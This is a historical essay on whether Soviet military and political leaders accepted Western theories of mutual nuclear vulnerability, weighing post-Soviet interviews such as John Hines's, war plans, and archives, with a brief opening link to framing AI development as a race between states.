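# Did Moscow accept Western deterrence theory? Evidence from post-Soviet interviews and archives

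## What Western deterrence theory claimed, and what accepting it would mean

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear punishment. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of nuclear weapons, and neither fired one at the other. American strategists developed a theory of why this peace held and how to keep it. In its best-known form, peace between nuclear powers depends on mutual vulnerability, which means that each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first.

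Many of these strategists assumed that Soviet planners thought the same way, while others were sure they did not. Outsiders could hardly check while the Soviet Union lasted, because Moscow kept its war plans and strategic debates secret. After 1989, former officers of the General Staff (the body that wrote Soviet military strategy and war plans), weapons designers and party officials began to give interviews, and some archives opened. Historians can now investigate what the people behind particular Soviet decisions had in mind. Their findings also bear on the development of artificial intelligence, which Western writers often describe as a contest between states in which the first to reach a decisive capability wins (the "race framing"). The Soviet case gives some idea of how safe it is to assume that a rival government shares one's own view.

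### The argument for mutual vulnerability

The theory begins with the destructiveness of the hydrogen bomb. In 1952, months before the first American test, three analysts at RAND, the US Air Force's civilian research arm, concluded that a large exchange against cities would amount to "national suicide for both sides" (Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated that their full force would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, and that the forces on alert alone would kill about 80 million (Unredacted, 2011, *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets*).

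Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if they can survive it and be used in response. The theory therefore depends on second-strike forces. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017), a Princeton dissertation on how both superpowers dealt with their vulnerability, defines these as forces that can withstand an attack meant to disarm them and then hit back. Such forces were harder to build than people supposed. *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham et al. 2021) reviews the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's 1959 argument that a retaliatory force must meet six requirements, including surviving a surprise attack and getting through the enemy's defences, and is useless if it fails any one of them.

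Once both sides clear them all, they are in what Americans called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), by the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green, sets out the conclusions theorists drew from MAD before arguing against them. They reasoned that no state can start a nuclear war without suffering destruction in return, so victory is impossible. Extra weapons are therefore useless, and states lose the military motive for arms races as well as the motive for war. The result is strategic stability, a balance in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by building more weapons. This does not strictly require parity, meaning rough equality of the two arsenals, because a smaller force is enough if enough of it survives an attack.

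The theory's attitude to defence strikes newcomers as perverse. Most governments would like to practise damage limitation, which means reducing the harm their country would suffer in a nuclear war. Green points out that in an all-out war they could do this in only two ways. They could target the other side's weapons and command posts rather than its cities, which is called counterforce, or they could protect their population with missile defences and shelters. Both reduce the enemy's ability to retaliate, and under this theory that ability is half of what keeps the peace. Accurate missiles and anti-missile systems therefore count as dangerous even when their owner has no wish to attack anyone.

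### Two arsenals on paper

Suppose that countries A and B each have 50 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. Each missile carries four warheads that can be aimed at separate targets, so each country has 200 warheads. Each country knows where the other's silos are, and one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. Both governments believe that 20 warheads on their cities would destroy their country.

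A fires half its missiles, which carry 100 warheads, two for each of B's silos. The chance that both miss a given silo is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. On average, two of B's missiles survive, with eight warheads in total, while A still has 100. If A had waited and B had fired first, A would have been left with eight. Eight warheads on cities would be horrific, but they fall short of the line, and a leader who thinks war is coming tonight has a reason to start it. He also knows that the other country's leader has made the same calculation.

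Now consider the case where each side still has 200 warheads but each missile carries only one, with 100 missiles in silos and 100 on submarines that the enemy cannot find. If A fires all its warheads, two at each silo, four silo missiles survive along with all 100 at sea. A then faces 104 warheads and has none left. If A fires one warhead at each silo and keeps the other 100, it faces 120. No first strike brings the number anywhere near 20. Building more missiles does not help A either, because the 100 at sea remain.

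| Forces on each side | B's warheads left after A strikes | Warheads that land on A |
|---|---|---|
| 50 four-warhead missiles in silos | 8 | 8 |
| The same, with less accurate warheads (50 per cent chance against a silo) | 50 | 50 |
| 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, 100 at sea | 104 | 104 |
| The same, and A has a defence that stops nine warheads in ten | 104 | about 10 |
| The same without the defence, but A can find and sink nine in ten of the missiles at sea | 14 | 14 |

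The second row shows why accuracy worried the theorists. With less accurate missiles, the first strike leaves 50 warheads for retaliation, well over the threshold. Better guidance alone cuts that to eight. The fourth row shows the trouble with defences. An imperfect defence is also most useful to the side that strikes first. The same defence would let through 20 of B's warheads if B fired all 200 at cities, but only about 10 of the 104 left after an American-style counterforce attack.

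These figures are averages, and no sensible government would risk its cities on them. They are also calculated as if B does nothing while A strikes, whereas in practice B can choose when to fire. A first strike starts a nuclear war and aims to disarm the other side. Preemption is a strike on an enemy believed to be about to launch. Launch under attack (in Russian *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*) means firing after one's own sensors detect incoming missiles but before those missiles land, so that they hit empty silos. Retaliation means firing only after absorbing the attack. A government that preempts will see it as self-defence, though the people under attack could not distinguish it from a first strike.

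### Four senses of acceptance

MAD refers both to the condition of mutual vulnerability and to the doctrine that governments should preserve that condition because it deters both sides. A government can admit that the condition exists and still detest it. This may partly explain why scholars have disagreed so widely about who accepted what. Milne finds three pictures in the literature. In the first, both superpowers came to regard their vulnerability as permanent and negotiated arms control on that basis. In the second, both rejected it, since each aimed weapons at the other's weapons. In the third, which is the conventional wisdom, the Americans accepted it and the Soviets denied it. It helps to separate four senses of "accept".

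Knowing the theory is the least demanding standard. A person meets it by having come across the argument and being able to state it, even without believing the theory or acting on it. Evidence would include translations of American books, footnotes in Soviet military journals, records of talks with American delegations, or an officer's memory of reading the speeches of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968.

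Believing the theory means judging that neither side can escape destruction. The best evidence of this belief is private: studies of how a war would turn out, minutes of meetings, and testimony from people who had no need to impress an audience. Milne tests such material with a few questions. Did officials think their forces could hold the damage to an acceptable level, or that one side could win? Did they think new weapons could upset the balance, or that a side that had lost its superiority could regain it? Did they fear an approaching "window of vulnerability" in which the enemy might be tempted to attack? Milne is right to emphasize whether people saw the condition as lasting, because a planner who thinks neither country could escape destruction this year but expects to have a way out in ten years believes only half of the theory. The American dispute of the 1970s was mostly about belief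 in this sense. The historian Richard Pipes argued that Moscow thought the better-prepared country could win.

Welcoming mutual vulnerability goes further. It means considering the condition desirable and stable, and therefore wanting the enemy's retaliatory force to survive. Almost nothing can show this except written or spoken statements, such as a memorandum that opposes a missile defence because it would frighten the other side, or testimony that a leader was glad of the stalemate. If a government turned down a promising counterforce weapon it could afford, that would only hint at such a view, since the government might have doubted that the weapon would work.

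Acting on the theory means building missiles that can survive an attack, building few or no defences, and making no preparations to strike first. Evidence of this kind is the most plentiful, because satellites can photograph silos and intelligence officers can watch exercises. In Moscow, the General Staff drew up the war plans, design bureaus and ministries produced the missiles, and the Defence Council, a small group of party, military and industrial leaders, decided defence policy. We may therefore be able to infer from a weapon what one of these bodies wanted, but very little about the others.

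Outsiders cannot tell from conduct alone whether a state has accepted deterrence theory. One general staff might regard mutual vulnerability as permanent and rather reassuring, while another would strike tomorrow if it thought it could get away with it, but has concluded that for now it cannot. Both would hold their fire in a crisis, harden their silos, send missiles to sea and practise getting their orders through. A foreign observer could watch them for twenty years without learning which one believed the theory and which was only deterred by the enemy's weapons. The difference would show only if a way out of mutual vulnerability appeared, or in what the officers told each other in private.

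Buying counterforce weapons is also ambiguous evidence of what a country believes. It may buy them because it rejects mutual vulnerability, because it expects deterrence to fail one day and would rather lose 60 million people than 100 million, or because a missile factory needs orders. Milne treats support for damage limitation as a sign that someone has not accepted mutual vulnerability. This works tolerably well for recorded arguments, in which people give their reasons, but much less well for weapons. She concedes that historians can only infer beliefs from what people said or wrote, and that both are open to bias.

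Testimony also has weaknesses. The largest collection is the BDM interviews, which John Hines led, mostly between 1990 and 1994. BDM, a Pentagon contractor, issued them in 1995. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that the interviewers knew memories could be faded or selective, but argued that documents rarely explain why anyone made a decision. Judging three of the four senses of acceptance depends mostly on knowing why, so interviews are necessary. A memory is more trustworthy when it agrees with a document or a deployed weapon.

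### What Washington did

American policy accepted the theory in only some of the same four senses. McNamara, the official most closely linked with the theory, called the damage that American forces must always be able to inflict "assured destruction". Burr shows that he used this concept to decide how large those forces should be. But he also advised President Kennedy against "minimum deterrence", a posture that relied on missile submarines alone and came about as close as possible to the second arsenal in the example above.

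Generals had long held a different view of what deters. In a 1950s speech, Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers of the Strategic Air Command, dismissed the fear of losing cities as a popular notion. He argued that professional soldiers were impressed by the ability to destroy their nuclear weapons, and he described an immediate attack on 954 targets that would do so. This is also a theory of deterrence, but it is nearly the opposite of the textbook one, because it holds that a country is safer the more thoroughly it can disarm its opponent.

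LeMay's approach survived in the war plan. From 1960 the United States had a single plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, describes its first version as in essence one massive nuclear strike. The Kennedy administration asked for more choice, and the version that took effect in August 1962 had five attack options. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), long top secret, lists two for use "under conditions of U.S. preemption". One was an attack on Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces, and the other added military targets outside the big cities. The other three options were for use on tactical warning, when enemy missiles were already in the air. The planners defined a preemptive attack as a response to "unequivocal strategic warning" that the Soviet Union or China was about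 to strike. Under their instructions, the aims of the war were to keep U.S. military superiority during and after it, and to hold the damage to a level "consistent with national survival and independence".

Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, writes that "preemption was always an option" and describes the basic choices as unchanged since 1962. He counts three preemptive options among the five available in 1971, whereas the official history counts two. The smallest sent about 3,200 weapons against 1,700 nuclear-related installations, and the largest sent 4,200 against 6,500 targets of all kinds, including urban industry. The two options that Burr calls retaliatory could follow radar warning of perhaps 15 minutes, so they allowed for launch under attack as well as retaliation in the strict sense.

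In a report prepared in 1971, a White House committee found that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force and so could not "significantly limit damage" to the United States. The Nixon years are a useful comparison because the government recorded at a high level that it believed itself vulnerable, yet kept the preemptive options. A reader of the war plan alone would not have guessed that it held this belief.

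The plan also did not reliably follow presidents' wishes. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger found the SIOP's options too large to be credible, and in 1974 they ordered limited nuclear options, which were plans to use a few nuclear weapons while trying to keep the war from growing. The new policy relied on sparing Soviet cities at first. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Mahnken introduces a set of essays on this gap between theory and practice. In one of them, the political scientist Scott Sagan reports that a general and a Pentagon official discovered in the 1980s that the target planners had defined "city" so that a strike meant to spare the cities would still have obliterated them.

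### Green and his critics

Green's book argues that American civilian leaders themselves chose to compete with the Soviet Union in nuclear arms. Defenders of the theory have usually called such competition an aberration, the work of generals and contractors who ignored what their political masters understood. Green went through American records from 1969 to 1979, the decade of détente and the first strategic arms treaties. He found that civilian leaders of both parties funded missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened silos, took up missile and civil defence from time to time, and planned for a long nuclear war. They negotiated limits on the number of weapons, where they thought the Soviet Union had the edge, and avoided limits on quality, where they thought the United States did.

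He argues that the stalemate was real but delicate. Small technical changes could make a government doubt whether its retaliatory force would still work in ten years. Creating that doubt in Moscow was useful even if both sides would still be destroyed in a war, because it could make Soviet leaders more cautious, force them to spend money on protecting their missiles, and reassure America's allies. A former senior intelligence official told him and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have sunk every Soviet missile submarine at sea "on a signal". He also cites a 1976 State Department forecast that a planned new missile would let an American first strike destroy nearly 90 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads by the mid-1980s.

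Charles Glaser, who helped to build the theory that Green attacks, answers him in the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues. He thinks the American deterrent was never delicate, because submarines, bombers and ICBMs backed one another up, and that someone who believes in mutual vulnerability can still respond vigorously when an enemy threatens his retaliatory force. He reluctantly concedes that Moscow had some reason to worry about its future ability to retaliate. His best objection is that the officials Green cites often praise counterforce weapons but hardly ever say the purpose is to undermine the Soviet deterrent. Fiona Cunningham adds that the records contain no worked-out idea of how a partial advantage would have helped in a crisis while the Soviet Union could still destroy a few American cities. Green replies that the peacetime benefits did not depend on having such an idea, and that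 if officials had written down an aim of undermining the Soviet deterrent, it would have been leaked to Congress.

There is no serious dispute that civilian leaders backed counterforce fairly consistently. Glaser himself agrees, and calls it a puzzle. The leaders' motive remains unsettled, and Sagan's story about the cities suggests that Green understates the military's role in the result.

Milne's longer survey, from Truman to Reagan, reaches a similar conclusion. She finds that the technical basis for a durable stalemate existed by the early to mid-1960s, but that officials in neither capital ever reached a steady consensus that it would last. Kennedy and McNamara thought the damage from a nuclear exchange would be unacceptable, while the armed services thought a bigger budget could secure a tolerable outcome. Under Reagan, the dominant view was that the United States could recover the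 advantage. Milne sees Soviet resistance to the idea of permanent vulnerability until about 1980. Her Soviet chapter rests on less evidence than the American ones, which draw on the papers of nine presidents, and it relies heavily on the post-Cold War interviews.

Green leaves open whether Moscow tried as hard as Washington to escape mutual vulnerability, pending the opening of more Russian archives. He suspects that the Americans tried harder because they had better technology, though he does not think the Soviets were uninterested. In the 1970s American officials took Soviet counterforce missiles, and Moscow's apparent refusal to accept a stalemate, as signs of bad intent. Glaser remarks that much of this critique applied equally to the United States, and in one respect more so, since it was ahead in counterforce and was not following its own theories of stability. Likewise, a preemptive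 option in a Soviet war plan cannot by itself prove that Moscow rejected mutual vulnerability, unless the preemptive options in the American plan, the SIOP, prove that Washington rejected it too.

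## The interviews with Soviet officers and officials, and the archives that opened

John Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, describes himself as an American army officer who trained as a Soviet specialist and worked among the government's defence analysts in the 1980s. He spent years in Washington arguing that the Soviet General Staff wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons and understood the logic of deterrence. Intelligence managers who disagreed cut his briefing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff from several hours to twelve minutes. After the Cold War, he went to Moscow to interview Soviet generals. He reproduced the interviews in two works from 1995, the BDM report for the Pentagon and an Edinburgh doctoral thesis.

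### The witnesses and the questions

The thesis contains interviews with 22 Soviet witnesses and seven Americans. Hines looked for people from rival parts of the Soviet system: the General Staff, the Strategic Rocket Forces (which operated the land-based missiles), the military research institutes, the missile industry and the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Seven of the Soviet witnesses matter most here.

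| Witness | Position | Interview records |
|---|---|---|
| Marshal Sergei Akhromeev | Chief of the General Staff, 1984–88 | 2 |
| General Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to successive chiefs of the General Staff | 7 |
| General Makhmut Gareev | Deputy chief of the General Staff, 1984–89 | 2 |
| General Vladimir Dvorkin | Director of the Rocket Forces' research institute | 1 |
| Colonel Vitalii Tsygichko | Head of a military intelligence team that modelled wars between the two alliances, 1967–77 | 6 |
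| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser in the Central Committee's defence industry department, 1967–85 | 2 |
| Iurii Mozzhorin | Director for 30 years of the missile industry's main research institute | 2 |

Hines asked everyone the same list of questions where he could. Some were blunt, such as whether the Soviet Union had accepted MAD and whether it was striving for superiority. He tried to interview witnesses alone, so that colleagues could not intimidate them or agree on a common answer, and he avoided telling them what others had said. He returned to the best-informed witnesses over three or four years and asked some questions again.

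The interviews for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, were difficult to conduct in Moscow in 1990. Many officials were afraid to be alone with a foreigner and came in groups, so Hines chatted politely with the group and then made separate appointments. Many also disliked tape recorders, so only some of the records are transcripts, and others come from notes or from the interviewer's memory soon afterwards. The three admit that they sometimes needed a provocative remark to get an answer, and that people who had arranged a meeting sometimes insisted on taking part. Danilevich gave his second interview in the office of another witness, General Iurii Kirshin, with Kirshin present.

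Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB defector, had claimed that in the early 1980s Moscow expected a Western nuclear attack. Hines checked this claim with three men who had worked in the General Staff at the time. Akhromeev called it a self-serving falsification and said that nobody had thought war imminent. Danilevich vividly remembered great tension, especially in 1983, but no war scare. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked directly for Akhromeev, said he could not recall a tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The tension seems well established, since two men remembered it independently, but the accounts differ on how close the General Staff thought war had come.

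### What they said about mutual vulnerability

Danilevich is the main witness on whether Moscow welcomed its vulnerability. According to Hines's notes of 5 March 1990, he said that the Soviets "never embraced vulnerability as desirable" and cited the development of mobile ICBMs as a sign of their concern. These notes are very short and give no context for the remark, but Hines reports no one who disagreed with it.

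In a recorded interview in September 1992, Hines asked Danilevich whether the Soviet Union had accepted MAD and whether it considered the balance stable. Danilevich replied that each side was ahead in some systems, but that with arsenals of that size the differences no longer mattered, because each could do unacceptable damage to the other under any conditions. This is a fair description of mutual vulnerability. But he added that "these were all theoretical conclusions". Hannibal had defeated the Romans against the odds, he said, and the Germans had defeated the Red Army in 1941. Part of the arsenal might never be used, and "you might not find the man who will press that button". He said that fear of such surprises forced the Soviet side to keep modernising its weapons and control systems.

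Hines cites the remark alongside his claim that Soviet strategists thought the balance unstable. Taken alone, it supports only the narrower claim that Danilevich accepted the arithmetic but doubted that a real war would go as calculated. Western theorists such as Wohlstetter had the same doubts. A planner can worry that his own missiles will not launch without rejecting deterrence theory, and he may be taking it very seriously.

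When Hines asked which years the "theoretical" remark referred to, Danilevich said he meant the latest period, which Hines takes to mean Gorbachev's. Hines quotes the remark in his analytical chapters without this qualification, so a reader would naturally apply it to the Brezhnev years.

Danilevich said that in those earlier years Soviet planners had even thought they could win a nuclear war by striking the Americans and then exploiting their general superiority. Until the beginning of the 1980s, they believed the country might survive. By then, he said, the arsenals had grown so large that even if a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of the enemy's weapons, the rest would destroy the Soviet state. If this is right, the General Staff fully accepted mutual vulnerability some fifteen years after McNamara built American policy around it.

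Yet in 1990 Danilevich had said that the Soviets regarded nuclear use as futile by the mid-1970s. Akhromeev's comments to Hines suggest how an officer could write a plan for victory while privately expecting a catastrophe. He said that the side that attacked preemptively would win in a military sense, but that in practical terms neither side would win.

Hines reports, drawing on comments Tsygichko wrote in December 1991, that Soviet strategists never examined MAD as a condition they should accept, much less pursue. Tsygichko attributed this to the official position that the Soviet Union did not threaten anyone. A government that takes that position cannot easily debate how many foreign cities it needs to be able to destroy. The lack of discussion therefore does not show that anyone had considered MAD and rejected it. Tsygichko granted that deterrence was to some extent mutual, because each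 side could retaliate.

Akhromeev looks like the best witness for the opposite view, but the notes of his February 1991 meeting with Hines do not fully support Hines's statement that, by Akhromeev's account, the Soviet Union had accepted nuclear deterrence by the late 1960s. In the notes, Akhromeev says that the country first acquired the means to respond massively in the late 1960s, which provided some stability, and that once a balance existed, deterrence "was true of both sides". This describes the strategic situation but does not show what anyone in Moscow thought of it. He dated the change in thinking slightly later, saying that by the early 1970s even the more conservative generals believed that nuclear weapons had no real military utility.

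Mozzhorin's testimony is better evidence of a decision. He said that Brezhnev supported deterrence although his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, opposed it, and that a Defence Council meeting in July 1969 in effect adopted the principles of deterrence as doctrine. But he described a commitment to being able to retaliate, and a government can want that ability without caring whether the other side has it too.

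### Parity, superiority and stability

Hines also argues, more boldly, that Soviet strategists considered the balance unstable and could imagine stability only when one side was clearly ahead. For the Soviet Union to be secure, it had to be that side. They based this view on technical calculations of nuclear power, which combined the number of weapons with their explosive yield and accuracy, and in which accuracy multiplied the effect of the other two. According to Kataev, they estimated that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. The example of countries A and B shows that the worry was reasonable, because a country that stopped building at parity might soon fall behind.

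There is good evidence that Moscow sought superiority. Tsygichko said that when the Soviet Union reached parity in the early 1970s, its political leaders set out to get ahead, and that parity became official policy only after 1985. Danilevich said, "Of course we strove to achieve superiority, just like you did." Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had spent decades testing missiles and warheads, thought the country had achieved it in some areas, including the number of launchers and the protection of silos. These men had little to gain from saying so to an American. Their accounts contradict Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who told Hines in 1991 that the Soviets had accepted parity.

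The evidence that the Soviets thought only superiority could be stable is much thinner. Hines names no witness for it, and he infers part of the picture from what Danilevich's comments "imply". Danilevich also switched between "superiority" and "parity" when discussing the 1970s. He said the General Staff believed at the time that it was behind in accuracy, survivability, command systems and naval forces, and that the American lead was growing. Some of the striving for superiority may have been an attempt to catch up.

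Akhromeev, the most senior witness, described stability much as an American arms controller would have. He said that tighter central control over the weapons had brought stability by the mid-1970s, and that the balance in Europe was good from 1972 to 1987. He feared that the American missile shield plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would upset strategic relations because a side that became invulnerable would press its advantage, which is also deterrence theory's objection to defences. But he was Gorbachev's adviser when he said this, and the Soviet government had been making the same case in public for years. His statements are therefore better evidence of Moscow's views in 1991 than of the General Staff's views in 1971.

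Soviet planners knew a good deal of the theory. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that McNamara's concepts had been important for Soviet analysis because they were "concrete", and Hines became convinced that Soviet strategists had borrowed from McNamara in the 1960s. Soviet planners also applied the theory's reasoning to the United States. Burr and Savranskaya recount, from the interviews with Kataev and Tsygichko, how Soviet analysts studied satellite photographs of American missile fields and saw that the silos had rather poor overhead cover and stood close to one another and to their launch centre. The high command concluded, as a RAND theorist would have, that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike.

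Burr and Savranskaya also draw on a conference of former American and Soviet policymakers held in the US state of Georgia in May 1994. The Soviet side had understood why Washington wanted stability in a crisis, but it kept building the heavy land-based missiles that Washington considered destabilising, because they were cheaper and because Soviet geography made it hard to deploy submarines.

### The Russian words for deterrence

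Soviet official translators used two Russian words for "deterrence". Hines explains that they translated American deterrence as *ustrashenie*, which means frightening someone, and Soviet deterrence as *sderzhivanie*, which means restraint or holding back. So when American officials gave speeches to reassure Moscow that their forces were only for deterrence, Soviet readers learned that the Americans relied on intimidation. Some American linguists did something similar when translating from Russian, rendering *voina*, the ordinary word for war, as "war-fighting".

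Dvorkin said that Soviet military specialists described their own doctrine with the phrase *ne dopustit*, "not to allow", rather than *sderzhivanie*. They called the American doctrine *sderzhivanie putem ustrasheniia*, or deterrence through terror. The Soviet Union would not allow the United States to believe that it could strike without suffering a devastating blow in return. It also would not allow American leaders to feel so secure and superior that they would try to impose their will in Europe or become adventurous in the Third World. Dvorkin recited this with such weary familiarity that Hines took it for a formula everyone in the Soviet nuclear establishment knew.

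The formula covers about half of Western deterrence theory. Its first part requires, as American strategists did, a retaliatory force that works and an enemy who knows it works. The rest resembles what those strategists called extended deterrence, the use of nuclear forces to protect interests beyond one's own borders. But the whole formula concerns what Americans must be made to believe. It does not include the idea that Moscow should be deterred too, or that the American ability to retaliate benefits anyone, so an officer could accept all of it and still want a perfect missile defence for his own country.

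Soviet usage was less consistent than Dvorkin suggested. In Hines's notes, Akhromeev applies *sderzhivanie putem ustrasheniia* to both sides, which may reflect the changed climate of 1991. Danilevich said that politicians had invented the term "deterrence" and that the military came to rely on it only later. He insisted that when the missiles were built, they were "weapons, not means of deterrence". The absence of a word for deterrence in a Soviet military text of the 1960s is therefore weak evidence that the writer lacked the idea.

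### How far to trust the testimony

Kataev's interview shows why recalled dates need caution. He listed the MX, an accurate American missile with several warheads, among the developments of the mid-1960s that had convinced Moscow that Washington was preparing a first strike. Hines objected that the MX programme began in the 1970s. Kataev told him he was wrong, saying that Soviet intelligence had picked up the expression "MX" in American research circles, possibly as early as 1963. Hines recorded the disagreement in a footnote but kept the mid-1960s date in his own summary. Kataev may well have remembered a real fear of American accuracy but attached a later missile's name to it. Even so, a ten-year error could change the answer to whether Moscow accepted its vulnerability in 1965 or in 1975.

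Hines also depended heavily on Danilevich, whom he calls "a very important collaborator" in the study and whose interviews take up 70 of the roughly 200 pages of Soviet and American testimony. The other witnesses were not fully independent of him or of one another. Tsygichko had done analysis under Danilevich's guidance in the early 1970s and thought very highly of him, so their agreement that Moscow never embraced MAD should count for rather less than two independent accounts. Two other witnesses, Kataev and Viktor Surikov (Mozzhorin's former deputy), gave Hines a "road map" of Soviet decision-making, which he used to judge how much weight each interview deserved.

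Hines relied a good deal on his own judgement to check what his interviewees told him. He names his years of work with American analysts as one of his most important tests, and he treats his surprise at some answers as a form of validation. Surprise is some protection against hearing only what one expects, but his main finding, that Soviet leaders were deeply committed to deterrence and afraid of nuclear war, is close to what he had been arguing in Washington ten years earlier.

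Some officers' testimony reflects a grudge against the arms industry. Gareev said that when Dmitrii Ustinov, a civilian from the industry, became defence minister in 1976, the military felt they "had been taken over by the enemy". Officers repeatedly blamed the industry for the size of the arsenal. By the early 1990s that arsenal looked like a cause of national ruin, so they had strong reason to want someone else held responsible. Kataev is more persuasive than the generals on this because he was criticising his own side. He described a factory director who asked Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them, the director replied, "But if you don't, how will we feed the workers?", and Ustinov took them.

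Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with its findings. He said so in a memorandum of 22 September 1995, summarised by Burr and Savranskaya, in which he also wrote that Hines had left BDM before finishing the report. He did not say which part was incomplete. The two editors conclude that he doubted the argument that industry had set the size of the missile force. His doubts do not affect what the witnesses said about MAD, but they do affect what the size of the force shows about doctrine. If missiles were built because factories needed orders, a thousand surplus warheads are weak evidence of doctrine. If Marshall was right to be sceptical, more of those warheads were there because soldiers or politicians wanted them, and the case that Moscow acted on the theory is weaker.

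The published interviews also include no members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and nobody from the Foreign Ministry. This may explain the sharpest disagreement about them. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and scholar who took part in the arms talks of 1969 to 1972, concluded that Soviet political and military leaders considered mutual deterrence basically stable and the best way to avoid nuclear war. Hines objects that on this point Garthoff relied mainly on open publications and on conversations with Soviet diplomats. The objection is fair, but a similar one could be made to Hines, who relied mainly on soldiers and weapons makers. Both men may have reported accurately what they heard from different parts of the government.

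### The written record

Hines tried repeatedly to see the files of the Central Committee and the Defence Ministry for the years after 1960, and failed. In 1995 anything later than 1963 was practically inaccessible, so he could not compare a witness's memory of a Brezhnev-era decision with the minutes. Even an open archive would have been hard to search, because the collections were vast and poorly indexed. Historians have had to rely on papers that left Moscow by other routes.

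The Voroshilov lectures reached the West through an Afghan colonel who attended the Soviet General Staff's academy from 1973 to 1975 and copied down much of the teaching word for word. He gave his notes to the American government in 1981, after the Soviet invasion of his country, and the National Defense University in Washington published them in three volumes from 1989. The lectures have a great advantage over the interviews because they were given in the 1970s, by lecturers who weren't thinking of American historians. Hines finds in them little confidence that the Soviet Union could win a nuclear war, and a list of targets for a preemptive strike that matches the one Danilevich gave him. At least one foreigner was in the classes, though, and the lectures show what the academy taught senior officers rather than what the Defence Council believed.

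Officers could argue with one another in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal. Most issues were classified until the Soviet Union dissolved. As the Cold War ended, the editors began to share back issues with selected Western scholars, and Garthoff was among the first to obtain a nearly complete set from the 1950s to 1990. Hines says that the journal and the lectures support the interviews wherever he and Garthoff both used them. An article in a restricted journal is good evidence that an idea was circulating, but weaker evidence that the minister or the general secretary shared it.

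Soviet officers wrote differently about war when their work was secret. In 1966 the same general edited two textbooks on tactics. The published one dealt mostly with nuclear war, while the secret one dealt entirely with conventional fighting under the threat of enemy nuclear use. According to Hines, the military did not publish the secret book's preference for conventional war until 1982. Until then, a foreigner who read only what was on sale in Moscow would have thought Soviet officers keener on nuclear weapons than they were. This is a reason to prefer restricted documents to open ones, and it weakens any argument from published doctrine, whether for or against Soviet acceptance of MAD.

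East European archives opened earlier and more widely than the Russian ones because the new governments had no reason to protect Soviet secrets. But documents can also be misleading. When East German papers on Warsaw Pact exercises became available in the early 1990s, some analysts read them as proof of a policy of nuclear first strike. According to Burr and Savranskaya's summary, Hines and his co-authors replied that this reading confused a first strike with preemption, since the exercises assumed that NATO would prepare to use nuclear weapons first. The exercise scripts do not show whether the planners believed that assumption or included it because doctrine required it.

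Kataev's papers are now at the Hoover Institution in California, so historians can check at least one important witness's testimony against the documents he kept. Other witnesses have added to their testimony, including Tsygichko, who published a book on Soviet military modelling in 2005 and joined a discussion among former planners from both alliances in Stockholm in 2006. The BDM report became public only in 2009, after Pentagon reviewers removed some passages, mostly on nuclear tests and the effects of weapons.

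Two documents that the witnesses described would be more useful than more interviews. One is the written decision of the July 1969 Defence Council meeting, which Grechko signed although he opposed it. The other is *Strategy of Deep Operations*, the top-secret three-volume manual that Danilevich's team wrote between 1977 and 1986 and that served as the basic reference for Soviet nuclear and conventional planning. Batenin told Hines that Gorbachev had a copy and never read it.

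## Soviet studies of nuclear war and the 1972 exercise

In 1976 the director of the CIA asked a group of outside experts, known as Team B, to study the data behind the intelligence agencies' regular estimate of Soviet nuclear forces and give a second opinion on what Moscow wanted. Richard Pipes led the group, which had twelve weeks. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the group judged that the Soviet leadership "seems to have concluded that nuclear war could be fought and won".

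Team B defined winning as the Soviet Union clearly predominating after a general nuclear war. It thought Soviet leaders gave the ability to win a high priority and might believe they could achieve it. Failing that, they would seek enough of an advantage to make them less afraid than the Americans of using nuclear weapons first. Team B claimed that Soviet leaders prepared for war as if it were unavoidable and would strike first if it seemed imminent, though it did not claim that they wanted one. It thought they saw no conflict between this and deterrence, because an enemy who expects to lose is unlikely to attack.

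Satellites and listening devices showed American intelligence which weapons the Soviet Union had, but not what it wanted them for. Team B said that analysts had filled this gap by "mirror-imaging", or expecting Soviet leaders to behave as Americans would in their place. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that the Russians did too. Team B thought this was a poor guide to a country where a long history of devastating invasions had made the threat of terrible losses at home familiar. It relied instead on Soviet doctrine and the scale of Soviet military programmes, including hardened command posts and civil defence.

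Pipes made the argument public in a 1977 *Commentary* magazine article. Burr and Savranskaya quote the version in his 1981 book, where he denied that Soviet leaders expected "mutual suicide" and wrote that they believed the better-prepared country could "win and emerge a viable society".

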